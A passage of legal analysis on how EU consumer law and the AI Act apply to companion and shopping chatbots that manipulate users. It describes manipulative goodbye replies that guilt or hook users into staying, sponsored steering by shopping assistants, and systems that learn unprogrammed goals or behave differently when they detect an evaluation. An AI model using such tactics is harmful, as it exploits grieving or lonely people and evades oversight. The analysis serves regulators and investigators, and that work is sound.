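Credulity could matter more for companion chatbots than it has for other products. Some users may sincerely believe that the character will suffer if they leave. An operator that advertises the character as having feelings can foresee this, and would struggle to argue that sensible people know better. The authority would still have to show that these users form an identifiable group, perhaps with evidence from their messages to the character.

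### A specific misfortune under Article 9(c)

Article 9(c) covers "any specific misfortune or circumstance", so a divorce, a diagnosis or an eviction notice can qualify for any consumer, whether or not they belong to a vulnerable group. The circumstance must be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement, and the trader must be aware of it and exploit it to influence a decision about the product.

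Article 9(c) has a stricter knowledge requirement than Article 5(3). It refers to a trader that "is aware" of the misfortune, while under Article 5(3) it is enough that the trader ought to have foreseen the vulnerability. Unlike a vulnerability under Article 5(3), a misfortune does not replace the average consumer as the benchmark. It is evidence of undue influence, but the authority must still show that the trader used a position of power to apply pressure. For example, a funeral insurer's chatbot that expresses sympathy and quotes a price has mentioned a misfortune but has not applied pressure.

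### The AI Act's closed list

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European Parliament's amendments added the last of these, widening the Commission's original proposal.

Under the European Commission's Guidelines, a vulnerability can be cognitive, emotional, physical or of another kind (paragraph 102), but it must result from belonging to one of the listed groups, because Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act uses the words "due to". Paragraph 103 excludes the vulnerabilities of all other groups, so the Commission treats this list as closed, although it treats the similar list in the UCPD as open. The wording of the AI Act supports a closed list, and so do the heavy fines, since a company should be able to tell in advance whom the ban protects.

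*Age* covers both children and older people. The Commission notes in paragraph 105 that children, meaning people under 18, are particularly prone to forming attachments to AI agents. Its examples include a toy that rewards a child for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and a game that analyses each child's behaviour and gives unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The example closest to a companion chatbot, in paragraph 116, is a system that simulates human emotional responses and so fosters unhealthy attachment, prolongs use and distorts a child's understanding of real relationships.

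The Commission sets no age threshold for older people. It writes that they "might" have reduced cognitive capacities or struggle with complex technology, and that they are vulnerable "in those cases". A chatbot that steers a confused eighty-year-old into an unnecessary insurance policy exploits a vulnerability due to age, but age alone should not be enough if the customer is alert.

*Disability* means a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment that, together with other barriers, hinders a person's participation in society. The Commission's example in paragraph 108 is a therapeutic chatbot for people with mental disabilities, which exploits their "limited intellectual capacities" to sell them expensive medical products or nudge them into harmful behaviour. The phrase confuses mental disability with limited intellect, since a person with severe depression may reason as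 well as anyone. The ban applies if the chatbot exploits any weakness that comes from the impairment, such as hopelessness about recovery. Users of the same chatbot who are only going through a bad month do not meet this definition, because they have no long-term impairment. An app that is simply inaccessible to disabled people does not exploit them.

The third category, a *specific* situation, is the most difficult. According to paragraph 109, it means a legal status or membership of a vulnerable social or economic group. Examples in Recital 29 include people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. The Commission prefers relatively stable, long-term characteristics but accepts that temporary unemployment, over-indebtedness or migration status may qualify. A budgeting chatbot that offers ruinous credit to users who are behind on several debts could therefore fall under the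 ban if the other conditions are met. Targeting people by phone model or city size would not normally be enough (paragraph 111).

A general chatbot can exploit a listed vulnerability even if its provider never meant to reach vulnerable people. In paragraph 112, the Commission describes a chatbot that identifies discontent among users who "happen to be migrants" and pushes them towards extremist views. This matters for systems that adapt to each user, because their providers can truthfully say they had no particular group in mind.

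Paragraph 109 also contains the exclusion that matters most for AI companions. It says that "grievances or loneliness" are not covered, because any person may experience them and they are not specific from a socio-economic perspective. The first reason is weak, since anyone can lose a job too. The second is better, but it depends on the Commission's shortening of the AI Act's "social *or* economic situation" to "socio-economic". In ordinary language, having no friends or family nearby is a social situation. A court could take that view, but the examples in recital 29 concern a person's position in society, so the Commission's reading is more likely to prevail.

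### A bereaved subscriber

The subscriber from the previous section, whose AI companion tells her she is once again leaving without saying goodbye, can serve as a test case. Suppose she is forty-five, healthy and in steady work.

| Provision | Whom it protects | What the trader must know | Does she qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCPD, Article 5(3) | An identifiable group, vulnerable through infirmity, age or credulity | It could reasonably have foreseen the vulnerability | Only if the list is open |
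| UCPD, Article 9(c) | Any consumer in a grave misfortune or circumstance | It is aware of the misfortune | Yes, if the trader is aware |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | People vulnerable due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | No intention needed | No |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Anyone | No intention to harm needed | Possibly |

Article 9(c) fits because her father's death is a specific and grave event, and the reply uses it to keep her paying. Article 5(3) fits poorly because grief is not an infirmity in any ordinary sense, and believing one should have said goodbye to a dying parent is not credulity.

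The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities excludes her. Strictly, paragraph 109 does not mention bereavement, because a "grievance" is a complaint and not grief, though its drafters may have had bereavement in mind. Their reason for the exclusion applies anyway, since anyone can lose a parent. Different facts could change the result. If her grief had become a lasting depressive illness, she might count as disabled, and if her father's death had left her with debts she could not pay, her economic situation might qualify. Being seventy-five would not be enough by itself, because a vulnerability caused by bereavement is not due to age. The Commission is not entirely consistent about this, since paragraph 117 mentions the isolation of many older people as something a system could exploit, although isolation is close to the loneliness it had excluded.

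A lonely subscriber who has suffered no particular loss also has a weaker case under Article 9(c). Loneliness can badly impair judgement, but a trader could argue that a condition lasting for years is not a "specific" circumstance. That argument is weaker if the user has described something definite, such as having spoken to nobody but the chatbot since his wife left in May.

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which bans harmful manipulation, might fill the gap. The Commission says it may cover the exploitation of loneliness (paragraph 109) and purposefully manipulative practices that take advantage of the vulnerabilities of unlisted groups (paragraph 125). But an authority would have to prove that there was a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique and that the ability to make an informed decision was appreciably impaired, neither of which Article 5(1)(b) requires.

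The facts of a case will often show that a manipulative technique was used. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Guidelines count techniques as manipulative if they exploit "situational factors" that make people easier to influence. In paragraph 129, which contrasts persuasion with manipulation, the Commission describes a manipulative system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. A companion chatbot that detects when a user is loneliest and makes its offers then would be doing much the same. The reply about the goodbye could well count as manipulative too.

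Impairment is harder to prove for a healthy adult because the Commission presumes it only for the listed groups. She may have fully understood the tactic behind the reply and decided to stay anyway. Article 5(1)(a) also does not cover a companion chatbot that is merely good company and charges lonely people a monthly fee. Its operator arguably profits from loneliness, as a dating agency does, but neither needs a manipulative technique to do so. Even where a technique and an impaired decision are clear, the ban requires significant harm.

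### When a stored disclosure becomes the trader's awareness

Article 9(c) fits the bereaved subscriber best, so her case depends on whether the trader counts as aware of the death even if no employee read her messages. If a trader is aware of what its own system stores and uses in its replies, the answer depends on how the system handles her disclosure.

Suppose the subscriber's message is stored only in an archived log that the model cannot access when it answers her request to cancel. The operator has the information but does not know it in any useful sense. The contrast with Article 5(3) supports this reading, because the legislature could have used similar wording here to cover everything a trader could have discovered. The operator would not be exploiting the information either, because the reply cannot depend on a message the model could not access.

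Many chatbots also have a memory feature. The system saves a short note, perhaps that the user's father died in March and that she regrets not saying goodbye, and adds it to the text the model processes in later conversations. The operator has built a tool that retains personal facts and acts on them. It would be strange if the company could benefit from the note when the character mentions her birthday but disown it when the character uses her father's death. The position is similar if the disclosure and the plea occur in the same conversation, because the model processes both.

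The operator's best objection is that awareness is a state of mind, and that a database note no employee has read is like an unopened letter. Unlike an unopened letter, however, the note affects what the company tells its customer, and Article 9(c) is concerned with that effect. A court might still require human knowledge. The authority could then look for an employee who knew that the system used such disclosures to retain subscribers, even if nobody knew about this particular woman. It is uncertain whether this general knowledge is enough, since the article refers to a *specific* misfortune.

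Paragraph 96 of the Guidelines contains a useful parallel, although it concerns the foreseeability of harm under the AI Act. The European Commission accepts there that a provider may be unable to foresee that somebody will become depressed because of private events that the provider does not know about and that lie outside the person's exchanges with the system. An event the user has described to the chatbot is part of those exchanges.

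Awareness is harder to establish when the system infers a misfortune than when the user discloses it. For example, a system may infer from late-night messages and a change in vocabulary that a user has probably suffered a loss. Knowing that a loss is probable is not quite awareness of a specific misfortune. But if the system pushes its offers harder as the probability rises, the operator is treating the guess as knowledge and would have little ground to object if the authority did too.

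Operators do not have to monitor the millions of confidences users share, because Article 9(c) covers only exploitation. An operator can give the character access to a note about a death in ordinary conversation and withhold it when the character handles prices, upgrades and cancellations. Investigators could check this by sending the same cancellation request many times, with and without the note. If the replies are more insistent or more personal when the note is present, the system is using it.

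### Whether everyone is vulnerable online

All these provisions assume that most adults are not vulnerable most of the time. Helberger and colleagues reject that assumption for digital markets. They argue that the UCPD treats vulnerability as a weakness in the consumer and ignores external factors, such as how heavily a trader exposes the consumer to a practice. They draw on the legal theorist Martha Albertson Fineman, who holds that vulnerability is an unavoidable part of having a body. They call the online version "digital vulnerability", a universal susceptibility to imbalances of power.

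Helberger and colleagues base their argument on *persuasion profiles*, estimates of how well different kinds of appeal work on a particular person. One customer may buy when an expert recommends something, another when it is about to sell out. A seller with such profiles can find the appeal that works on each customer, so it doesn't need to look for people who are weak in general. Helberger and colleagues mention chatbots and virtual assistants as systems that learn about their users and may trigger or even create vulnerabilities. For example, a new subscriber to a companion chatbot has little to fear from losing the character, but after a year of daily conversation, the threat of losing it may be very effective.

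Critics reply that a category that includes everyone is useless. Norbert Reich, whom Helberger and colleagues cite, wanted to keep vulnerability separate from the ordinary weakness of consumers. Busch and colleagues agree that the line between average and vulnerable consumers is becoming harder to draw, but they warn that calling all consumers vulnerable would make the concept "legally irrelevant". Technology companies including Apple, TikTok and Snapchat supported their project, but the point is logically sound. If every user belongs to the vulnerable group, its average member is the average user, and Article 5(3) changes nothing. Children would then lose the protection of a separate standard.

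The other common reply concerns legal certainty. It became prominent in 2026, while the Commission was preparing the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), its proposed replacement for the UCPD. CIPL (2026), a think tank on data policy, objected that vulnerability is highly subjective and will almost inevitably fluctuate over time. CCIA, a technology industry association, held a discussion on the subject in Brussels that September. Its account, *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026), adds that companies would have to collect or infer more about people's health and circumstances to find out who is vulnerable at a given moment, whereas EU data protection law requires them to collect as little as possible.

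This argument is good for an ordinary online shop, which may know nothing about a customer except a delivery address, but poor for a companion chatbot that stores what users have said about their losses. The operator of such a chatbot can protect vulnerable users by making less use of the data it holds.

The latest version of the digital vulnerability argument avoids part of the criticism. In *Digital Fairness Act*, a policy brief written before the proposal appeared, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) want the law to state that exploiting digital vulnerability breaches professional diligence. The authority would then examine what the trader did, without having to place the consumer in a group. They also want traders to prove that their designs do not exploit anyone. That would help with chatbots, whose operators hold nearly all the evidence, but proving the absence of exploitation across millions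 of conversations may be impossible. They quote an earlier article by Hans Micklitz and colleagues that contains a more workable rule, under which the trader must explain itself once there is some indication of an unfair practice.

Digital vulnerability remains a proposal for reform. KKV's *Public consultation*, a response by Finland's competition and consumer authority, takes the sensible middle position that all consumers may be vulnerable from time to time, while groups such as children and the elderly may need targeted protection. Current law can accommodate much of this by placing the average consumer in the user's actual situation, including any attachment that the system encouraged.

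### Misfortune in the proposed definition

The Commission published its proposal for the DFA on 11 November 2026. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) compares the proposed Article 5(3) with the current one. The proposal replaces "mental or physical infirmity" with disability, keeps age and credulity, and adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. According to the blog, the addition comes from the misfortune factor in Article 9(c).

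This would remove the main obstacle to using Article 5(3) for the bereaved subscriber, because a parent's death would no longer have to count as an infirmity. It could also change what an authority has to prove. Her bereavement is only evidence of undue influence under Article 9(c), but under the new Article 5(3) it could determine the benchmark, so an authority would ask how the average bereaved person reacts to the reply about the goodbye. That would help even in a case based on professional diligence, where the authority doesn't have to show pressure or a position of power.

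According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the substance of the UCPD's general clause carries over into the regulation. If this includes the present test of foreseeability, an authority using Article 5(3) could avoid the dispute about whether a stored note counts as awareness. It would only need to show that the operator of an app where people talk about their lives could expect some of them to be grieving. But if the requirement of an identifiable group also carries over, it will be hard to reconcile with the word "specific". The closer a description comes to one person's misfortune, the less it describes a group. Bereaved people are a recognisable group, for example, but people who regret not having said goodbye to a parent are not.

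The proposal does not adopt the theory of digital vulnerability. A contented thirty-year-old whose chatbot has learned which compliments make him spend money has suffered no misfortune, so he would remain an average consumer. The DFA also would not require companies to investigate their customers' lives, which CCIA had feared it would. Its separate rule against harmful personalised pricing applies only where the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that a consumer is a minor or vulnerable, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that traders need not process additional data to find out.

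Both sides in a dispute under the current directive could cite the new wording. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists it among changes that consolidate how people already interpret the UCPD, which would support treating grief as a vulnerability today. A trader would answer that the Commission had no need to add misfortune to Article 5(3) if it was already there. The trader has the better argument on the text of the directive, because in 2005 the legislature included misfortune in Article 9(c) but not in Article 5(3).

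## Showing that a decision was materially distorted

Unless the blacklist applies, an authority that has found pressure in a chatbot's messages must also show that the pressure changed a consumer's decision. The practice must impair the consumer's ability to decide (or, if it is aggressive, their freedom of choice), and that impairment must lead to a different decision.

Either impairment or causation can be missing. Suppose a subscriber clicks "cancel", reads that her companion chatbot will miss her, and stays because she remembers she has already paid until March. The plea may have been manipulative, but it did not cause her decision. If the chatbot had instead truthfully reminded her that she had paid until March, the message would have caused her to stay, but it would have improved her ability to decide.

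### Why a likely effect is enough

The authority does not have to find a customer who decided differently. In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), case C-281/12, the Court of Justice concluded from the definition that an unfair practice must be *likely* to cause a different decision. Article 8 likewise covers aggressive practices that are only likely to have that effect.

*Canal Digital Danmark* (2016), case C-611/14, shows how a court can reason about likelihood. A Danish court was hearing a criminal case against a television company whose subscribers paid a monthly charge, plus a six-monthly charge for the card that decoded the broadcasts. The question was whether the company could highlight the monthly charge in its marketing and make the other one less conspicuous. The Court of Justice held that this practice is misleading if it is likely to give average consumers the false impression that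 the price is favourable, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Danish court had to check both points in the circumstances of the case. IPPT's *Dividing subscription fees into monthly and six-monthly components* overstates the ruling when it summarises it as a rule that such marketing must count as misleading.

An authority can follow the same two steps with a chatbot. If a shopping assistant repeats a low monthly price and mentions a large activation fee once, in the middle of a long reply, the authority can first infer what customers will probably believe and then what they will probably do.

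The authority only has to show that the chatbot was likely to materially distort a consumer's decision, but it must still establish as fact what the chatbot wrote, to whom and when. National law determines who bears the burden of proof.

The Commission may have set the threshold slightly too low. In paragraph 80 of its Guidelines on the AI Act, it cites *Canal Digital* for the rule that a likely effect suffices, but explains "likely" as "capable", which is a weaker requirement. A mildly worded plea is capable of keeping one subscriber in ten thousand, but few people would call that result likely. A trader could reasonably ask a court to apply the stricter word, "likely", because that is the word in the UCPD.

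### How early a transactional decision begins

In *Trento Sviluppo*, an Italian supermarket group advertised a two-week promotion in March 2008 with reductions of up to 50%. A man went to a supermarket in Trento during the promotion, found that a laptop advertised in it was not available, and complained to the AGCM. The authority fined the company that ran the supermarket and the one that had launched the promotion.

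On appeal, the Council of State asked whether false or deceptive information is enough to make a practice misleading, or whether the information must also be likely to affect a consumer's decision. The language versions of Article 6 differed on this point. The Court held that both conditions must be met. If a shopping chatbot says it spent the weekend hiking, the statement is false, but it is misleading under Article 6 only if it is likely to affect a decision about a product.

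The man had not bought the laptop, so the Court also considered what decision the leaflet could have affected. It held that a transactional decision includes any decision "directly related" to whether to buy, in particular the decision to enter the shop, because the definition is broad and the directive applies before, during and after a transaction.

This helps an authority in cases about chatbots that sell. Clicking on an advertisement that opens a chat with a shopping assistant is much like entering a shop, and so is following the assistant's link to the checkout. If the assistant attracted the customer with a discount that did not exist, it has affected a transactional decision even if she leaves without paying. But the words "directly related" limit which decisions count. The Court mentioned the trip to the supermarket when it framed the problem, but in its answer it named only entering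 the shop.

### Whether continuing to chat counts

Companion chatbots are a harder case, because much of their influence is on how long people keep chatting. A user might say goodnight, read the chatbot's plea to stay, and keep chatting for another forty minutes. It is doubtful whether he has taken a transactional decision, because the definition does not mention using a product.

The Commission's 2021 guidance on the UCPD nevertheless treats continuing to use a service, for instance by scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision. The guidance does not bind courts, but its reasoning is sensible for services that earn money from attention. A companion chatbot funded by advertising sells more advertising the longer the user stays, much as the supermarket profits once a shopper is inside.

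The objection to this reading is that it makes almost every decision transactional, including the decision to keep watching a television series because each episode ends on a cliffhanger. The Court did not go this far in *Trento Sviluppo*, where it linked entering the shop to a possible purchase. However, even a wide concept of a decision does not make every cliffhanger unfair, because the authority must still show that the trader impaired the viewer's ability to decide.

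Under the present directive, the answer should depend on how the operator earns its money. If the user pays for messages in credits, each further message involves a payment, so the case is easy. If advertisements or personal data pay for the service, the Commission's view is plausible, and the Italian courts' finding that Facebook users' data has economic value supports it. The case is weakest for a subscription with unlimited use, because another forty minutes costs the user nothing extra and may cost the operator money. The authority would then do better to link the pleas to a later decision, such as renewing the subscription.

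The proposed Digital Fairness Act would largely end this debate. According to Sibony and colleagues, its Article 3(3) clarifies that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. As with the new wording on misfortune, a trader could object that this changes the law rather than clarifying it. The objection is weaker here because the Commission had published its view on continued use five years earlier. Until the proposal becomes law, an authority should not let a whole case depend on this point.

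The AI Act avoids the problem because Article 5(1)(a) refers simply to "a decision", which can include staying in a conversation, whether or not anyone earns anything from it.

### Objective, effect and causal link under the AI Act

A manipulative technique can fall under the AI Act's ban because of either its objective or its effect, though the Commission excludes minor influence in paragraph 76 of the Guidelines. Under paragraph 79, an informed decision requires knowing, among other things, the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect one's own behaviour. Taken literally, the last requirement would make most decisions in a chat with a companion chatbot uninformed, because hardly anyone knows how its replies affect how long they stay. A court should probably treat this requirement as one consideration among others.

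The objective can belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself, since a system can pursue implicit goals that nobody programmed (paragraph 82). The Commission distinguishes this objective from the system's intended purpose. The instructions for a companion app will describe friendly conversation, so an authority seeking a manipulative objective has to look elsewhere, for example at how the company rewarded the model during training. An objective of retaining subscribers does not by itself show an objective of distorting their behaviour, because every subscription business wants to keep its customers. The authority needs evidence that the company meant to keep them by impairing their judgement, or that its system had learned to do so.

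An authority that proves a bad objective may still have to consider effects. The Commission calls intent a sufficient condition in paragraph 83, but in paragraph 84 it writes that a plausible causal link between technique and effect is "always necessary". The two statements are consistent if an authority that proves the objective must still show that the technique could work. For example, a company that instructs its chatbot to hypnotise customers with a string of emojis has a manipulative objective, but the emojis could not plausibly distort a customer's decision.

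Under paragraph 84, the evidence relevant to a likely effect includes existing scientific knowledge and methods, as well as information about the system's impact on people's behaviour in real life. The scientific evidence comes mostly from published experiments, and the information about real-life impact comes mostly from the company.

### What experiments on companions have found

Experiments on manipulative design began before chatbots became popular. In a behavioural study that the Commission published in 2022, vulnerable consumers who encountered dark patterns (manipulative interface designs) chose against their own preferences about 51% of the time, compared with about 47% for average consumers. The small gap suggests that such designs also work on average consumers. Some people choose against their preferences even on a neutral page, so neither figure measures the effect of dark patterns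 alone.

The best evidence on companion chatbots comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper on how chatbots reply when a user says goodbye. People said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other datasets. They did so more often in longer conversations.

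In an audit, the researchers collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six apps. Two of the researchers classified the replies and found emotional manipulation in 37.4% of those from the five commercial apps. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a well-being app called Flourish, produced none, so the rate across all six was about 31%. A language model wrote the users' messages and the researchers supplied the farewells, although the paper's abstract describes the goodbyes as real. The audit therefore shows how these apps replied after a short, artificial conversation, but not how often actual users receive such replies or whether the replies affect them.

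To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each chatted for fifteen minutes with Jessie, a companion that the researchers had built with GPT-4, and then sent a farewell. Jessie answered with one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten more minutes. The last column below gives the effect on the number of messages as Cohen's *d*, the difference from the neutral reply divided by the typical spread between people. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

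| Jessie's reply | Average seconds spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Effect on messages (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | – |
| Has one more thing to say | 97.8 | 3.60 | 1.31 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63.3 | 1.59 | 0.61 |
| Demands an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 0.67 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43.1 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Exists only for the user and needs them | 41.7 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

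All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one did, and because people were randomly assigned to the replies, the differences are hard to explain by anything else. The paper's claim that such messages increase engagement by up to 14 times makes the effect sound larger than it was, because people who received a neutral goodbye hardly wrote anything. In absolute terms, the most effective reply added about three messages and 82 seconds.

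The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75% of these, the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and many users were just being polite. This is evidence that people kept talking when they wanted to stop. It also counts against an operator's claim that users stayed because they were enjoying themselves, as does the finding that enjoyment did not explain the effect in any condition.

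Curiosity explained much of the effect of the most successful reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages. Guilt explained none of the effect, although two of the replies seem designed to produce it. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to have no effect after one short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. The experiment therefore offers little support for a case based on guilt, but it does not rule out guilt working on someone who has talked to the same character for a year. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, but neither period is long enough to resemble a relationship.

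Curiosity's success in keeping users in a conversation is awkward for an authority, because a person who stays to hear one more thing has changed her behaviour, but it is debatable whether the chatbot impaired her ability to decide. The character may then say something worth hearing, as a good storyteller would. But if it repeats the trick at each goodbye with nothing to say, it has created a false expectation, and the rules on misleading practices may fit better.

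In the final experiment, 1,137 people read an exchange from an invented app and rated their reactions. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using the app averaged 74 after the arm-grabbing reply and 46 after a neutral one. It averaged 43 after the "one more thing" reply, which was not statistically different from neutral, even though participants recognised that reply as more manipulative. An authority that relies on complaints may therefore hear about the crudest replies but miss the most effective one.

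All four experiments and audits measured time, messages or intentions, and nobody in them bought, renewed or cancelled anything. Their value as evidence under the UCPD therefore depends largely on whether continuing to chat is a transactional decision. They are directly relevant to whether a technique can change behaviour, which matters under the AI Act.

### What experiments on shopping assistants add

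*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that comes closer to the UCPD's subject. Participants browsed a real catalogue of eBooks and chose one to receive afterwards. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so without any steering about 20% of choices should have been sponsored books. One group used an ordinary search page that ranked these books near the top. A second group used a chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally. A third used a chatbot that argued for them.

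This design is a good model for an authority that wants to commission its own test. Because the sponsored books were picked at random, the company could not argue that customers chose them for being better. Comparing the two chatbot groups shows roughly how much the persuasion added to the effect of placement, which matters because *Compass Banca* treats the mere presentation of an offer leniently. The researchers also told participants about the sponsorship afterwards and let them choose again. This is about as close as an experiment can come to showing what somebody would have decided otherwise, although some people will switch out of annoyance and others will stick with their first choice to seem consistent.

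According to the introduction to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), earlier randomised research with human participants has found that persuasion in conversation changes choices of sponsored products. The paper examines a less obvious method, in which a shopping assistant asks questions before recommending anything and can favour the questions that suit its sponsor. For example, if the sponsored laptop has the best battery, the assistant asks the customer how many hours she works away from a socket, but never asks about weight, which she cares about more. She answers truthfully, and the part of the system that ranks the laptops follows her answers and has no information about which one is sponsored.

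An investigator who checked only the final ranking would find nothing wrong. The test was synthetic, with no human shoppers, so it shows that this kind of steering is possible, but not how many real customers it would affect. It also included cases where the sponsored product was the best choice, so steering customers towards it would not disadvantage them. To investigate a real assistant, the authority would need to compare the questions the assistant asks with and without a sponsor.

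### What a company's own test can prove

Companies routinely run A/B tests, in which they randomly show users different versions of a message or feature and compare the results. Such a test involves the product and customers at issue, so it can be better evidence than any published experiment.

Suppose 20,000 subscribers to a companion app click "cancel". The company shows half of them a plain confirmation page, and the character pleads with the other half to stay. With the plain page, 1,500 of 10,000 people (15%) keep their subscription. With the plea, 2,100 of 10,000 (21%) do, a difference of 6 percentage points.

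Chance alone produces some difference between two random groups. The standard error measures how much:

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 10,000 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0054, or 0.54 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Chance is therefore not a credible explanation for the effect, and the company can hardly deny that the plea changed decisions.

On balance, the plea kept 600 people who would otherwise have left. The test cannot identify them among the 2,100 who stayed, because the other 1,500 would probably have stayed anyway. It also measures only the net effect. If the plea annoyed 100 people enough to leave when they would have stayed after a plain page, it must have kept 700 who would otherwise have left.

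Sample size matters as much as the result. With a million people in each group, a rise from 15% to 15.2% would be highly statistically significant, but it would be little evidence that the message seriously impaired anybody's judgement. With 200 people in a group, even a strong plea might produce no clear result. A statistically significant effect is not necessarily "appreciable", and neither the UCPD nor the AI Act sets a percentage at which it becomes so. The fact that 79% cancelled despite the plea does not settle whether it materially distorted decisions either, because the average-consumer benchmark is not a statistical test.

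A more serious problem is that persuasion can produce the same numbers. Suppose the company tests a third page that correctly tells subscribers they have two months of unused credit and will lose it if they cancel. Again 2,100 of 10,000 stay. The difference, standard error and confidence interval are identical, but this page gave people a relevant fact. *Evidence review of Online Choice Architecture and consumer and competition harm*, published by the British government, makes a similar point about buying with one click, which saves some people effort and leads others into purchases they did not want. An A/B test measures whether a decision changed, but how it was changed also matters under the law.

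A court can judge this partly from the message itself, because unused credit is relevant to a decision about cancelling and a fictional character's fear of death is not. Later cancellations can also help. Suppose that 150 of the 1,500 people who stayed after the plain page cancel within a month, compared with 525 of the 2,100 who stayed after the plea. If the 1,500 who would have stayed anyway behave alike in both groups, they account for 150 of the 525 cancellations. The other 375 come from the 600 people whom the plea kept, so nearly two thirds of them soon reversed their decision. If 225 people cancel after staying in response to the page about unused credit, the same calculation gives only 75 of 600, or one in eight.

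This pattern would be good evidence that the plea overrode what people wanted. It isn't proof, because some may have given the character a fair second chance and been disappointed. Few cancellations within the month could also mislead, because if the character pleads each time somebody tries to cancel, few people will manage to leave and the company's customers will appear contented.

With a language model, the authority must also check what the company tested. If the model writes a new plea for each subscriber, the company has compared two sets of instructions or two versions of the model, rather than two messages. An average of 6 points may then combine a few extremely effective replies with many that have no effect.

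### Records to request

No single document is likely to prove distortion, so an authority should ask for several kinds and check them against one another.

| Record | What it can help to prove | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| All A/B tests on offers, goodbyes and cancellations, including abandoned ones | That a change in the system caused different decisions | The company may submit only the tests that suit it, or stop measuring before regret appears |
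| A random sample of complete conversations | How the chatbot applied pressure, and how often | Examples chosen by the company look too mild; those found by searching for "please don't go" look too severe |
| The operator's instructions to the model, with dates | What the company asked the system to do | A model may plead without instructions, or ignore an instruction not to |
| Training goals and the ratings used in training | Whether the model earned rewards for keeping people | A reward for long conversations also rewards good company |
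| Later cancellations, refunds and use | Whether customers regretted their decisions | Low figures may only mean that leaving is difficult |
| Complaints | How users experienced the messages | People rarely complain about influence they did not notice or mind |
| Internal messages and design documents | The company's objective | Employees boast about effects nobody measured, and cautious companies write little down |
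| Tests with simulated users | How the system replies to thousands of identical requests | A simulated user cannot show whether a real person would have given in |

Dates matter because the operator may replace the model or its instructions every few weeks. A test from March proves little about a conversation in June unless the authority can show that the same version was running. The authority should also repeat some of the company's tests unannounced. The Guidelines mention systems that learn to recognise an evaluation and suspend undesired behaviour until it is over.

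The company holds nearly all of this evidence. Article 12 of the UCPD allows courts and authorities to require a trader to substantiate its factual claims, such as that only two rooms are left, but it does not require the trader to prove that a plea had no effect. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, asks the legislature to adjust the burden of proof in favour of consumers. Even without a reform, a court can draw conclusions from the evidence it has, as far as national procedure allows. If a company tested a plea on thousands of subscribers, kept using it and then cannot produce the results, a judge may well suspect that the results showed what the authority alleges.

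The Digital Fairness Act would make some of this proof unnecessary. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that Article 10(1) of the proposal prohibits online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The word "otherwise" suggests that the Commission regards manipulation as one form of distortion, so an authority that shows likely manipulation may not have to prove separately that people would have decided differently. A trader would answer that the manipulation must still distort economic behaviour. It is also unsettled whether what a chatbot says is part of how a trader designs or operates an interface, although "operating" seems broad enough to include it.

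The proposal is clearer about paid recommendations by agents that can conclude contracts for a consumer. As Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains, Article 26(4)(b) would require such an agent to disclose any payment its provider receives for proposing a contract, and to obtain the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer had chosen to let it buy without asking. A breach would be unfair in itself, so the authority could rely on the missing disclosure without proving that the payment changed what anybody bought. A shopping assistant that only recommends products probably falls outside this rule, so the authority would still have to prove that its sponsored advice was likely to affect consumers' decisions.

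## Significant harm and the limits of the comparison with consumer law

Under the UCPD, a consumer authority only has to prove undue influence and its likely effect on a decision. Both relevant bans in the AI Act also require that the distorted behaviour cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. This condition will probably decide more chatbot cases than any other, since most pushy chatbots cause their users to lose only a few euros or part of an evening.

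The legislature changed the harm condition during the negotiations. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2024), in *Regulating AI*, reproduce the successive drafts. The Commission's first version, from 2021, covered only physical or psychological harm but set no minimum. In June 2023 the European Parliament replaced this with "significant harm" of any kind, which brought in financial losses and left out minor injuries. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a commentary on the first version, had already pointed out that the ban covers decisions unrelated to buying, which the UCPD does not cover, but that the harm requirement removes much of this extra coverage. The same is true of the final text.

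### Types of harm

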